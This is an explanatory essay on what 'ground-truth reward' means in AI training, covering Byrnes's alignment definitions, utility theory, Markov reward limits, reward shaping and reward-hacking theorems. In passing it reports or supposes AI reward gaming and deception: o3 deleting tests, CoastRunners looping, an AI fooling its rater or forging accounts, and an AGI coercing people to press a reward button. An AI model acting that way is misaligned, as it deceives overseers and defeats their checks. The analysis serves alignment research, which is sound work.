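# Ground-truth reward in AI training: a function of world trajectories or human feedback

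## Two meanings of "ground-truth reward"

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an AI by trial and error. The AI acts and gets a numerical score, called the reward, for how well it did. A learning algorithm then adjusts the AI so that behavior that led to high rewards becomes more frequent. Reinforcement learning first became widely known through programs that play board games and video games, and AI companies now also use it to train chatbots and coding assistants.

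Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, often describe part of their problem as making the "ground-truth reward" agree with what we want. This can mean two things. The first is that every possible course of events in the world has a correct reward, which the reward in training should match. The second is that the reward is a person's rating of what the AI did, which evaluates the world as that person imperfectly understands it. If an AI convinces its rater that it did work it never did, it earns a high reward in the second sense but a low one in the first.

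### Policy, reward and value

At each step the AI takes an action, such as a chess move or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward. The policy is the AI's rule for choosing actions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define it as a mapping from the history so far (all past actions and observations) to a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the reward it can expect over a whole run, which researchers commonly write as a sum:

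r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the expression is the sum of the rewards.

A trajectory is one complete run of events. In a simulator, it consists of the simulator's states and the AI's actions. A *world trajectory*, written τ, is everything that happens in the world over the relevant period, including what no sensor, program or person observes.

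Chess is a clear example. The program receives +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw. The reward is 0 after every move but the last, so the total (with γ = 1) is the result of the game. A few lines of code compute it, without relying on anyone's opinion, by testing whether the king is under attack and has no legal escape. The board contains all the information the code needs.

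A reward that arrives only at the end of a game is little help in choosing move twelve. Many systems therefore train a second component, the learned value function, to estimate how much reward a position or a plan will lead to. If draws never happened, a value of 0.6 would mean expecting to win 80% of games from that position and lose 20%, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The function starts out with random settings, and training corrects it using the results of actual games. Its estimate for a position can be badly wrong, whereas the +1 at the end always goes to the player who gave checkmate. In the least contentious sense of "ground truth", the reward is the figure that training uses to correct the estimate.

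Even in chess, though, the code doesn't establish that winning was the goal. A coach who wants a practice partner for beginners would be poorly served by a program that maximises this reward, because it would beat every pupil. The reward function scores the result correctly, but whether that result is what somebody wanted depends on who chose the reward and why.

### When the reward starts from a person's rating

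Most useful tasks have no equivalent of checkmate. Nobody can write a short program that tests whether an email is tactful or a business well run. As Leike and colleagues put the difficulty, games come with a score, while in real tasks the objective is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the user. Their proposal is reward modelling, and it works in a loop:

1. The AI acts and produces trajectories.
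2. A person looks at some of them and gives feedback, for instance a score, or a choice between two attempts.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback.
4. The reward model's predictions serve as the reward in training the policy, while the person goes on rating new behaviour.

Using a model to predict human ratings saves labour, because an AI may need weeks of continuous play to learn a single video game, and no one can rate every step. The training signal, the number that the learning algorithm receives, is then the model's prediction of the human rating. That number can be wrong because the model mispredicted what the person would have said or because the person misjudged the work.

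More data can help a reward model match human ratings, but it doesn't correct mistakes in those ratings. Leike and colleagues observe that a large enough model with unlimited data from the right distribution could learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case as a lookup table. This assumes that the ratings in the table are correct.

### Byrnes's definition

The phrase "agree with what we want" comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the principles of the human brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, part of a series he first published in early 2022, he splits the problem of giving an AGI the intended motivations into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment, as he defines it, requires a ground-truth reward function that outputs "rewards that agree with what we want". Inner alignment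 concerns the learned value function, whose estimate of how good a plan is should match the plan's "eventual reward".

Byrnes's January 2026 revision changed the title and added several sections, but left the sentence defining outer alignment unchanged from the earlier edition, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*. The only change to the pair of definitions is from "value function" to "learned value function", which makes the contrast with the reward clearer.

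Later in the post, Byrnes gives a longer version that narrows what "we want" means. The reward code should output higher numbers when the AGI satisfies its designer's intentions and lower numbers when it does not. Those intentions might be one programmer's unwritten ideas, or they might be set out in a 700-page book on ethical conduct for an AGI that a team has agreed to follow. Byrnes thinks nobody has any idea how to turn such a book into code that outputs a ground-truth reward.

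His examples show that by "ground-truth reward" he means something a running program can emit. In AI safety via debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers before a judge, and "+1 for winning" is an easy reward to generate. A reward for giving the right answer is not easy to generate when the person asking does not know the answer. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has an AI learn a person's goals by watching and interacting with that person. He says it is only a desideratum, not a ground-truth reward function.

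### The objection of April 2025

The most pointed criticism of the definition came in the comments on *steve2152's Shortform* (Byrnes, 2019), a page of short notes on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Byrnes opened the page in 2019, but the exchange dates from about April 2025. He began it by remarking that his "outer misalignment" was more or less what others call specification gaming, and that he had just updated his post to say so. The post's changelog dates that update to April 2025.

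The user Towards_Keeperhood replied that the split into outer and inner might not make sense, and gave two arguments. In the first, which they soon dropped, they interpreted "what we want" as humanity's extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer). The second was that speaking of a plan's "eventual reward" seems to imply "an objective reward for trajectories of the universe", but Byrnes probably meant that people, ideally with good tools for inspecting the AI's internals, say whether something was good or bad. In that case the ground-truth reward is "an evaluation function on the human's (imperfect) world model".

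A world model is an internal picture of what exists and how it behaves. The complaint is that a rater never evaluates the world directly. She evaluates her picture of it, and Towards_Keeperhood drew three problems from this:

- **Incoherent ratings.** People do not hand out rewards that fit any single consistent scale of value, even over the world as they themselves picture it. Towards_Keeperhood thought this the most tractable of the three, since some procedure for extrapolating from inconsistent ratings might do tolerably well.
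- **False beliefs.** The reward depends on what the rater believes, and some of what she believes is probably false. Training must therefore not give the AI an incentive to make her believe false things. One hopeful remedy is for the AI to model its operators, translate between their picture of the world and its own, and flag any mismatch that matters.
- **Questions nobody can answer yet.** Would it be good to fill the universe with computers running a certain kind of program? People are confused about conscious experience and do not know, so the honest rating would often be "I don't know yet", including in cases of great importance. A concept such as consciousness may also have no clean counterpart in a more accurate picture of the world, and people may have values that they do not yet know about.

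Towards_Keeperhood gave the most weight to the last problem. If ratings are unavailable exactly where a powerful AI would be most useful, making the learned value function agree with them is the wrong target, and it is better to ask how the function will generalise beyond them. Towards_Keeperhood explicitly assumed that the signal is something like human feedback. The argument would also apply to hand-written reward code unless that code could evaluate what is good better than people can.

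Byrnes thought he had been misunderstood. He pictures an AI broadly like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, with a part of its source code labeled "reward". In chess that part outputs +1, −1 or 0, and in an Atari game it often outputs the score. He wrote that it is therefore obvious and uncontroversial what the reward is, unless the AI hacks its own code. He added that he meant "alignment" in a narrower sense than extrapolated volition. He also held that a perfect reward function would not make inner alignment unnecessary, because an AI of this type chooses among plans with its learned value function, which may not match the reward. The two then argued this last point using an imagined all-knowing oracle.

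The reply settles which number is the reward, but not what that number tracks. If the labelled part of the code reads a button under a person's finger, its output is as definite as checkmate but still depends on what she believes when she presses. Byrnes considers this design in his own post, with a "Reward" button to be pressed whenever the AGI does what its owner means. He rejects it because the AGI could end up torturing people unless they press the button. He also grants there that humans cannot always judge whether an AGI is doing the right thing, so he and Towards_Keeperhood do not disagree much about the facts. Byrnes is right that we can say what an agent was trained on without a metaphysics of correct rewards, but Towards_Keeperhood is also right that "agree with what we want" compares the reward with something that is not in the source code.

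### Three uses of "ground truth"

Much of the confusion comes from a single expression doing three jobs.

In Byrnes's reply, "ground-truth reward" means *the output of the reward code*, so it exists only while that code runs. In another thread on his page, he discusses o3, an OpenAI model that users had caught cheating, for example by deleting the tests that a program was supposed to pass. He defines reward hacking as getting a high reward through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want, and objects to applying the term here because a customer's session normally involves no reward. The cheating may be an after-effect of reward hacking in training, or it may have another cause.

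This use is somewhat confusing in reward modelling, where the labelled part of the code would output the reward model's prediction, which is an estimate of the human rating. It is less confusing to call the number that reaches the learning algorithm the "training signal", whatever its origin, and to keep "ground-truth reward" for what training treats as correct, which is the human rating when a reward model is used.

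"Ground truth" can also mean *the standard that the designers want met*. The intended reward, written R*, measures how good a trajectory is by that standard, whether or not anyone can compute it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI learned to collect points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. The reward code worked as written, but the boat scored poorly on R*. Leike and colleagues offer a short proof that a "correct" reward function exists in a related sense. If the set of all histories in which the AI behaves acceptably is not empty, then a function that gives a reward every few steps, if and only if the history belongs to that set, will make every optimal policy behave acceptably. The proof is sound but not very informative, since anyone who could write down the set would already have solved the problem. Leike and colleagues add that a reward model must still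 be able to represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

Experimenters use the term in the remaining sense, for *a programmed stand-in for what people want*. They cannot measure R*, so they pick a task with a known score and treat that score as the human objective. They can also replace the human rater with a program that picks whichever of two attempts scored higher. Leike and colleagues reproduce such results from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues on Atari games, in which the game's own score serves as the "true" reward. In one experiment, the researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward from the model rose over time while its game score collapsed. Across nine games, the learned reward followed the score well in some, such as Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private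 Eye.

These results are good evidence that a policy can exploit differences between a reward model and the function it is supposed to recover. Because the game score is defined as the true reward, they provide no evidence about how human ratings differ from what people want. A game score can also be a poor guide to what anyone wanted from the game, as in CoastRunners.

Let τ be what happens in the world, o(τ) the part of it that a rater sees, b(o(τ)) what she then believes happened, and e(b(o(τ))) the rating she gives the world as she believes it to be. Training on human feedback has access only to this rating. When theorists ask that the ground-truth reward agree with what we want, do they require e(b(o(τ))) to match R*(τ), and if so, on which trajectories and how closely? Or do they require only that the rater correctly evaluate the world she believes in, even where her beliefs are false?

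## Reward as a function of everything that happens in the world

Asking whether a rating matches R*(τ) assumes that R*(τ) exists. R* would be a function that takes a complete world trajectory τ and returns one number.

The definition assumes that the designers have a standard detailed enough to compare any two courses of events. It also lets the standard depend on anything in the trajectory, including events that leave no trace by the end. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) separates preferences over "world-states", which are snapshots of the universe at one instant, from preferences over "world-trajectories", and argues that many ordinary goals concern trajectories. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot contains enough information to show whether that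 happened, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Ngo also borrows an example from Rohin Shah, in which a musician who wants to play a whole song would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

### From preferences to numbers

A ranking of trajectories from worst to best would not be enough to guide an AI. It rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so it has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster, and a ranking doesn't settle how much risk the gain is worth. The standard argument that suitable numbers exist relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved it in 1947. It starts from preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of trajectories with a probability for each. Write A ≽ B if the designers like lottery A at least as much as lottery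 B. The argument has four premises:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both if the designers are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some probability p makes the designers indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when a gamble between A and some third lottery C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.

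If all four hold, each trajectory τ has a utility u(τ) such that the designers prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, the average of u weighted by the probabilities. The preferences determine u except for its scale and zero point, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no choice. This u is the natural candidate for R*.

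Suppose an AI has to salvage a flooded archive. In the best trajectory, it saves the original documents, and in the worst, everything rots. In a third, ranked between these two, the AI photographs every page before the originals rot. We assign the worst trajectory a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the designers are indifferent between getting the photographs for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of saving the originals and a 30% chance of losing everything, the photographs have a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

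That number can then be used to rank plans the designers were never asked about. A plan with even chances of the originals and the photographs has an expected utility of 0.85, which beats the 0.8 of a plan with an 80% chance of the originals and a 20% chance of losing everything. If the worst outcome is instead scored 10 and the best 30, the photographs score 24 and the two plans 27 and 26, so the order stays the same. The 0.7 represents the odds at which the designers would gamble, not an amount of goodness that existed before anyone chose.

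The designers also have to treat the description of each trajectory as true and complete. They compare "the originals rot" with "the originals survive", regardless of what they would have believed had they visited the archive. This is an important difference from rating work they have watched. Most of the preferences in the argument are therefore hypothetical, since nobody can take in a description of everything that happens.

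### Do real people satisfy the premises?

Completeness is the premise that philosophers most readily give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgments a person already has and doesn't require anyone to form new ones. Suppose the archivist can save either the baptism registers or a local poet's letters, and cannot say which matters more. If she were indifferent, adding one postcard to the registers would make her prefer them. If she still cannot say which matters more after the postcard is added, she was not indifferent and has no ranking of the two.

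Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require instead that such gaps can be filled without breaking the other rules, particularly transitivity. But she could fill them in several ways, each giving a different utility function. Without further judgments from her, none of these functions can be singled out as the intended reward.

Violations of transitivity look more like mistakes. Someone might compare three flats at £900, £940 and £980 a month, each slightly nicer than the last, and ignore rent differences below £50. She would prefer the second flat to the first and the third to the second, but she would also prefer the first to the third, because £80 is too much to ignore. Most people would revise one of these choices once they noticed that their preferences were circular.

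Continuity seems to fail when people refuse to risk one thing for any amount of another. A parent may say that no improvement to the family's house would justify any risk to a child's life, however small. A single utility number cannot represent that attitude, but a pair of numbers can, one for safety and one for the house, if the house matters only when safety is equal. But the same parent probably accepts the small risk of driving the child to the swimming pool, so the refusal may not extend to very small risks.

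The most famous counterexample is to independence and comes from the economist Maurice Allais. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* uses it to illustrate the premise. People first choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise, and many take the chance of five million. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second requires the reverse. Some people stand by both choices after seeing the arithmetic.

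Designers can also break independence by writing a specification that looks sensible. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show this for objectives that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose an autonomous taxi must get the highest average speed score without letting its average safety margin fall below zero.

| Route | Speed score | Safety margin |
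|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 3 | −1 |
| Slow lane | 0 | +1 |

The main road beats the shortcut because the shortcut breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss sends the taxi down the slow lane half the time. Mixed with the main road, the slow lane gives an average speed of 0.5 and a margin of 0.5. Mixed with the shortcut, it gives an average speed of 1.5 and a margin of exactly 0, which just meets the limit, so the shortcut now wins. Adding the same alternative to both options has reversed the preference, which a utility function doesn't allow. To have a utility function, the designers would have to give up this kind of limit and instead penalize risk and weigh that penalty against speed.

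Bowling and colleagues discuss psychological evidence, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's, that people's behavior departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. They reply that expressing a goal is different from the behavior that emerges in pursuing it, and that their results assume people can express all goals rationally. This is a fair defence of the mathematics but a weaker argument that R* exists for actual people, because somebody still has to decide which violations are slips and which are part of what the person wants. That decision is harder for the archivist's silence than for the flat-hunter's circle, which is easy to call a slip.

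### Paying the total out step by step

Even if the premises hold, training still has to deliver R*(τ) as a reward, and reinforcement learning usually works with rewards at successive steps. One option is to give the whole reward at the end, as in chess, but for the thousand-year book the reward would arrive only after a thousand years.

Bowling and colleagues give a general way to split the total. Let h be the history so far and t the next step, and define utility for unfinished histories as well. The reward for t is then the change it makes:

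r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one, so a step-by-step reward always exists in principle. But computing it can require remembering everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the most recent state and action.

A broken promise shows what a Markov reward leaves out. A hospice robot looks after a dying man who owns a valuable watch. It may or may not promise to bury the watch with him. After his death it either buries the watch or sells it to raise money for the hospice. Nobody else hears the promise, and the robot keeps no record. Suppose the designers' preferences give these values:

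| What the robot does | R* |
|---|---|
| Makes no promise, sells the watch | 1 |
| Makes no promise, buries the watch | 0.5 |
| Promises to bury the watch, and does | 0.8 |
| Promises to bury the watch, then sells it | 0 |

Both histories with a sale end in the same state, with the man dead, the money at the hospice and no one who remembers a promise, so a reward based on the final state must score them equally. Markov rewards at each step don't help, because the robot sells the watch from the same state whether or not it made a promise, and so gets the same reward for selling. A penalty for making the promise would apply equally to a robot that kept it. If the rewards are added up, the difference in total reward between selling and burying must be the same with or without a promise. But in the table, selling scores 0.5 more than burying without a promise and 0.8 less with one.

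*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in some environments, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In the paper's setup, Alice has a task in mind and chooses a reward function for Bob, who learns to maximise reward. The result holds whether Alice defines her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories.

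One task that a Markov reward cannot express is "always move in the same direction." In a grid where the state is just the agent's position, exactly four policies satisfy this task: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes those four strictly better than every other policy.

A smaller case with two states and two actions in each shows why. Alice accepts only the policies that take different actions in the two states. If both policies are optimal, each action must be a best choice in each state, so a policy that takes the same action in both states is also optimal, even though Alice doesn't accept it.

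Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. For each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested whether a Markov reward could express each one. In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want, so we can infer little about real tasks from the proportions, but the failures aren't limited to contrived cases. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward function if one exists. They show, however, that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function working in all of them, so Alice may need to know where Bob will act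 before she can write his reward.

Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition that preferences must meet. They call it Temporal γ-Indifference. In terms of utilities, for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. What happens first may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. With γ(t) = 1, the designers must be indifferent between a coin toss for "t, then A" or "B" and a coin toss for "t, then B" or "A", so they don't mind which of the futures gets delayed. Preferences that satisfy this condition and the four earlier premises are exactly those that a Markov reward, with such discounts, can represent. The watch violates it. Let t be the promise, A the sale and B the burial. Without the promise the difference is 0.5, so after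 the promise it would have to lie between 0 and 0.5, and it is −0.8.

Adding the promise to the state solves this problem. If the state records that the system made a promise, the sale happens in a different state and can earn a different reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that Abel and several co-authors later resolved the two-state example by enlarging the state in this way. These results therefore limit how a mechanism that keeps little record of the past can deliver a reward, but they aren't evidence that R* doesn't exist.

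A reward that depends on past events needs a record of them, and deciding who keeps that record is a hard problem. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who sets the goal for a separate agent, which they call the case of "objective goals". The name can mislead, because the designer's preferences are over histories of the designer's own observations. Those may include more than the agent observes, but they are still only part of what happens. If the agent makes a promise that only a dying man hears, the promise isn't in the designer's history, and no reward computed from that history can penalise breaking it.

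### Every policy is optimal for some function

A different objection is that every policy is optimal for some function of the world trajectory, so knowing only that an AI maximises such a function rules out no behavior. For any policy π, even one that twitches a robot's motors according to a list of random numbers, we can define a function that scores a trajectory 1 if every action in it is one that π could have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The policy π always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it is optimal.

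Ngo credits this observation to Shah, who made it against an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI alignment field. Yudkowsky had argued that strong enough optimisation should remove the kinds of incoherence that people could predict in advance, because incoherent agents waste resources. His example was a traveller who pays to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. In Ngo's version each leg costs $50, so she ends up where she began, $150 poorer. Her preferences are circular if they are over cities, but if they are over trajectories, she may simply like round trips. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any history of behaviour.

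Ngo raises two objections to restoring some content by allowing only preferences over states. The restriction rules out reasonable goals like the thousand-year book, and it doesn't show that the traveller is incoherent, since she never returns to quite the same state. She is older, perhaps sunburned, and has new memories. To call her incoherent, we must decide that such differences don't count, and that decision rests on what people regard as important, not on a theorem. Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by his overall argument.

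The same move works on Allais's example. Someone who takes the sure million may say that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain million than after choosing between two long shots. A world trajectory includes what she turned down, so the two outcomes are different trajectories, and her choices no longer violate independence. This explanation is plausible in her case, but without some limit on such explanations, people could explain away every violation, and the premises would no longer rule out any choices.

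The objection does not refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the theorem takes a person's preferences as its input, and she can be asked about lotteries she will never face. But it does undercut any attempt to determine what the reward should be from the fact that it is a function on trajectories. The points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners also define such a function, and anyone who cared only about the average number of points would satisfy all four premises. Anyone who claims that each trajectory has a correct reward therefore needs to justify calling it correct, since the premises guarantee only consistency, and even a preference for a boat to spin in circles forever can be consistent.

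### A rating is a function of the trajectory too

The objective reward and the rater's evaluation that Towards_Keeperhood contrasts are both functions of the world trajectory τ. The rater is part of that trajectory, which includes the light reaching her eyes, what she then believes and the key she presses, so τ determines her rating. The expression e(b(o(τ))) from the previous section already has this form, and is shortened to F(τ) below.

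The rating is still a function of the trajectory even though the rater might have typed another number on a day when she was less tired, because that day would belong to another trajectory. This holds even if her beliefs are false, or the AI made them false, since the deception is also part of what happens. A reward model's output is also a function of the trajectory, provided that τ includes the computer that runs the model, and so is any sensor reading. The only gap is that F is undefined on trajectories where nobody types a rating, unless someone adds a rule for those cases.

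Suppose the hospice manager rates the robot. She never hears about promises, so she gives 1 whenever it sells the watch and 0.5 whenever it buries it. For the trajectory with the broken promise, F is 1 and R* is 0. Both numbers are definite, since she did type 1 and the trajectory did deserve 0 by the designers' standard. F is much easier to use, though that isn't evidence that the manager judged well. F depends only on what the robot does with the watch, so a Markov reward can express it, whereas a Markov reward can express R* only if the state includes the promise.

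The two readings of "ground-truth reward" are therefore different functions on the same set of trajectories. F is easier to compute, because recording it requires only a keyboard and a cable. To compute R*, the designers would need to know about the promise and everything else that matters in the trajectory, and they would need a settled view of how much each thing counts. They may have neither.

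## When two reward functions on trajectories agree

Suppose R* exists, and let R be the reward used in training, which is also a function of the trajectory. A policy π makes some trajectories more likely than others, so we can score it by J*(π), the expected value of R*, and by J(π), the expected value of R. The regret of training on R is the highest J* of any policy minus the J* of the policy that training finds.

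Suppose an AI manages a pension fund and can bring about any of 1,000 trajectories. R equals R* on 999 of them, whose values are evenly spaced from 0 to 9. In the remaining trajectory, the AI forges the accounts, and R assigns it +10 while R* assigns it −10.

R is wrong by 20 on one trajectory in 1,000, so its average error is 0.02. But an optimiser that can pick any trajectory will pick the one with the forged accounts, because R gives it the highest score, 10. The true reward for that trajectory is −10, and the best available was 9, so the regret is 19, the largest possible here.

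| What "R agrees with R*" might require | In the example |
|---|---|
| R(τ) = R*(τ) for every trajectory | Fails on one trajectory |
| R and R* rank all policies in the same order | Fails |
| R and R* have the same best policies | Fails |
| The average error is small | Holds (0.02) |
| R and R* are highly correlated on the trajectories of some reference policy | Holds (0.97 if the reference policy picks at random) |
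| The policy that training finds has low regret | Fails (19) |

Equal values imply the same ranking, which implies the same best policies. A small average error and a high correlation don't imply any of these, or low regret.

A limit on R's *largest* error would be enough to limit the regret. If R is never wrong by more than ε, the regret is at most 2ε, because R can overstate the value of the chosen policy by at most ε and understate the value of the best one by at most ε. But *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that in many realistic cases the training reward differs from the true one by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. Giving the AI less control would also help. If no policy could make the forgery happen in more than 1 in 1,000 runs, the regret would be at most 0.02.

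### Changes to a reward that make no difference

Training doesn't require two reward functions to have equal values, because the scale and zero point of R* are arbitrary. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that numerical distance is therefore a poor measure of agreement. Multiplying R* by a million gives a function that is far from R* but ranks all policies identically. R*/1,000,000 and −R*/1,000,000 are close together, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

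Designers can also change when the reward arrives. A robot courier earns 10 for bringing a parcel from the ground floor to the fifth, where every run ends, and loses 0.1 for each floor it travels. To speed up learning, its designers might add 1 for each floor it climbs. The robot would then get the most reward by going up and down between two floors, since it gains 1 and loses 0.2 on each round trip.

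Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe way to add such rewards in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designers assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add this to the reward whenever the AI moves from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the courier's potential is its floor number and γ = 1. Going up a floor still adds 1, but going down now subtracts 1, so every completed run gains exactly 5, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out the general case, in which the extra rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) because the potentials in between cancel. The first term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, so neither does the total. In runs that do end, this also requires the final potential to be the same for every policy, as it is for the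 courier.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn shaping reward, though people sometimes say it earns none. If every state has potential −10 and γ is 0.9, each step earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, whether or not it is part of a loop. But every policy collects the same discounted total of 10, so looping brings no advantage.

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, though it is usually introduced as a change that preserves the best ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it shifts every policy's value by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the converse, that subtracting the same constant from the total reward of every possible trajectory is always potential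 shaping, apart from changes to transitions that can't occur. For a reward on whole trajectories, then, shaping from a fixed starting state only adds a constant.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of added reward is safe if the designers know nothing about the environment. If they know the environment, they can also safely redistribute the reward for an action among the states it might lead to, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that two Markov rewards (rewards that depend only on the latest step) rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and this redistribution.

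It is riskier if R and R* agree only on which policies are best. Suppose three policies are worth 10, 9 and −10 by R*, and 10, −10 and 9 by R. The first policy is best by both, but real training often falls short of the optimum, and the second-best policy by R is the worst by R*.

### Ruling out reversals

Perhaps R could be coarser than R*, as long as it never ranked two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that π′ is better by one and worse by the other:

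J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. A tie under one function and a strict preference under the other don't count as a reversal.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under R*. If the robot simply chooses a set of rooms, an R that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. If R counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen under R, but lower under R*.

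The first case also fails if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 by both functions. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 by R and 1 by R*. R therefore ranks the attic policy above the kitchen policy, and R* ranks it below.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the environment has finitely many states and actions, every state is reachable, and the rewards are Markov. Their result covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy in it the same value. The result still holds for only the policies that are nearly optimal under R, or only the nearly deterministic ones, because both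 sets contain open sets.

A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction in which visits should change to raise the value. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in visits raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. That change is always possible when the full range of policies is available.

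For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable reward with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the proof by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. It also applies the definition to AIs that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. Such a model can reverse the order of two policies even when R equals R*, so the AI can do what its designers would reject. In this case, a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a way to avoid the problem.

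The unhackability theorem is correct, but it counts a reversal worth 0.001 the same as one worth 19. It also counts harmless reversals, in which a policy scores badly by R and well by R*. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward may never be hacked. But they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem. Whether optimising R is safe depends on how large the reversals are and whether training would lead to them.

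### From distance to regret

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, deals with the size of reversals. It is a family of distance measures, and computing one takes three steps:

1. Remove everything due to shaping and redistribution. One way is to subtract from each reward what some fixed policy would expect to earn from that state, and add back the discounted amount it would expect from the next state.
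2. Rescale both functions to a standard size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues then prove a bound for any environment with finitely many states and actions. If π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ by R, then

J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) ≤ U × (max J* − min J*) × distance(R*, R)

for some constant U. The left side is the regret of moving from π₁ to π₂. They also prove a matching lower bound: with another constant L in place of U, some pair of policies loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. An earlier measure called EPIC has no bound of this form, and a newer one, in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), comes with a bound for optimal policies.

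How small the distance must be depends on U, which can differ between environments. In the pension fund example, the angle between the two standardised rewards, which is one of the STARC measures, is about 14 degrees for 1,000 trajectories. With a million trajectories and still only one forgery, the angle is under half a degree, but the regret remains 19, the full range of R*. The theorem still holds because U is larger in the larger environment. A small angle might therefore guarantee nothing useful for an AI acting in the open world.

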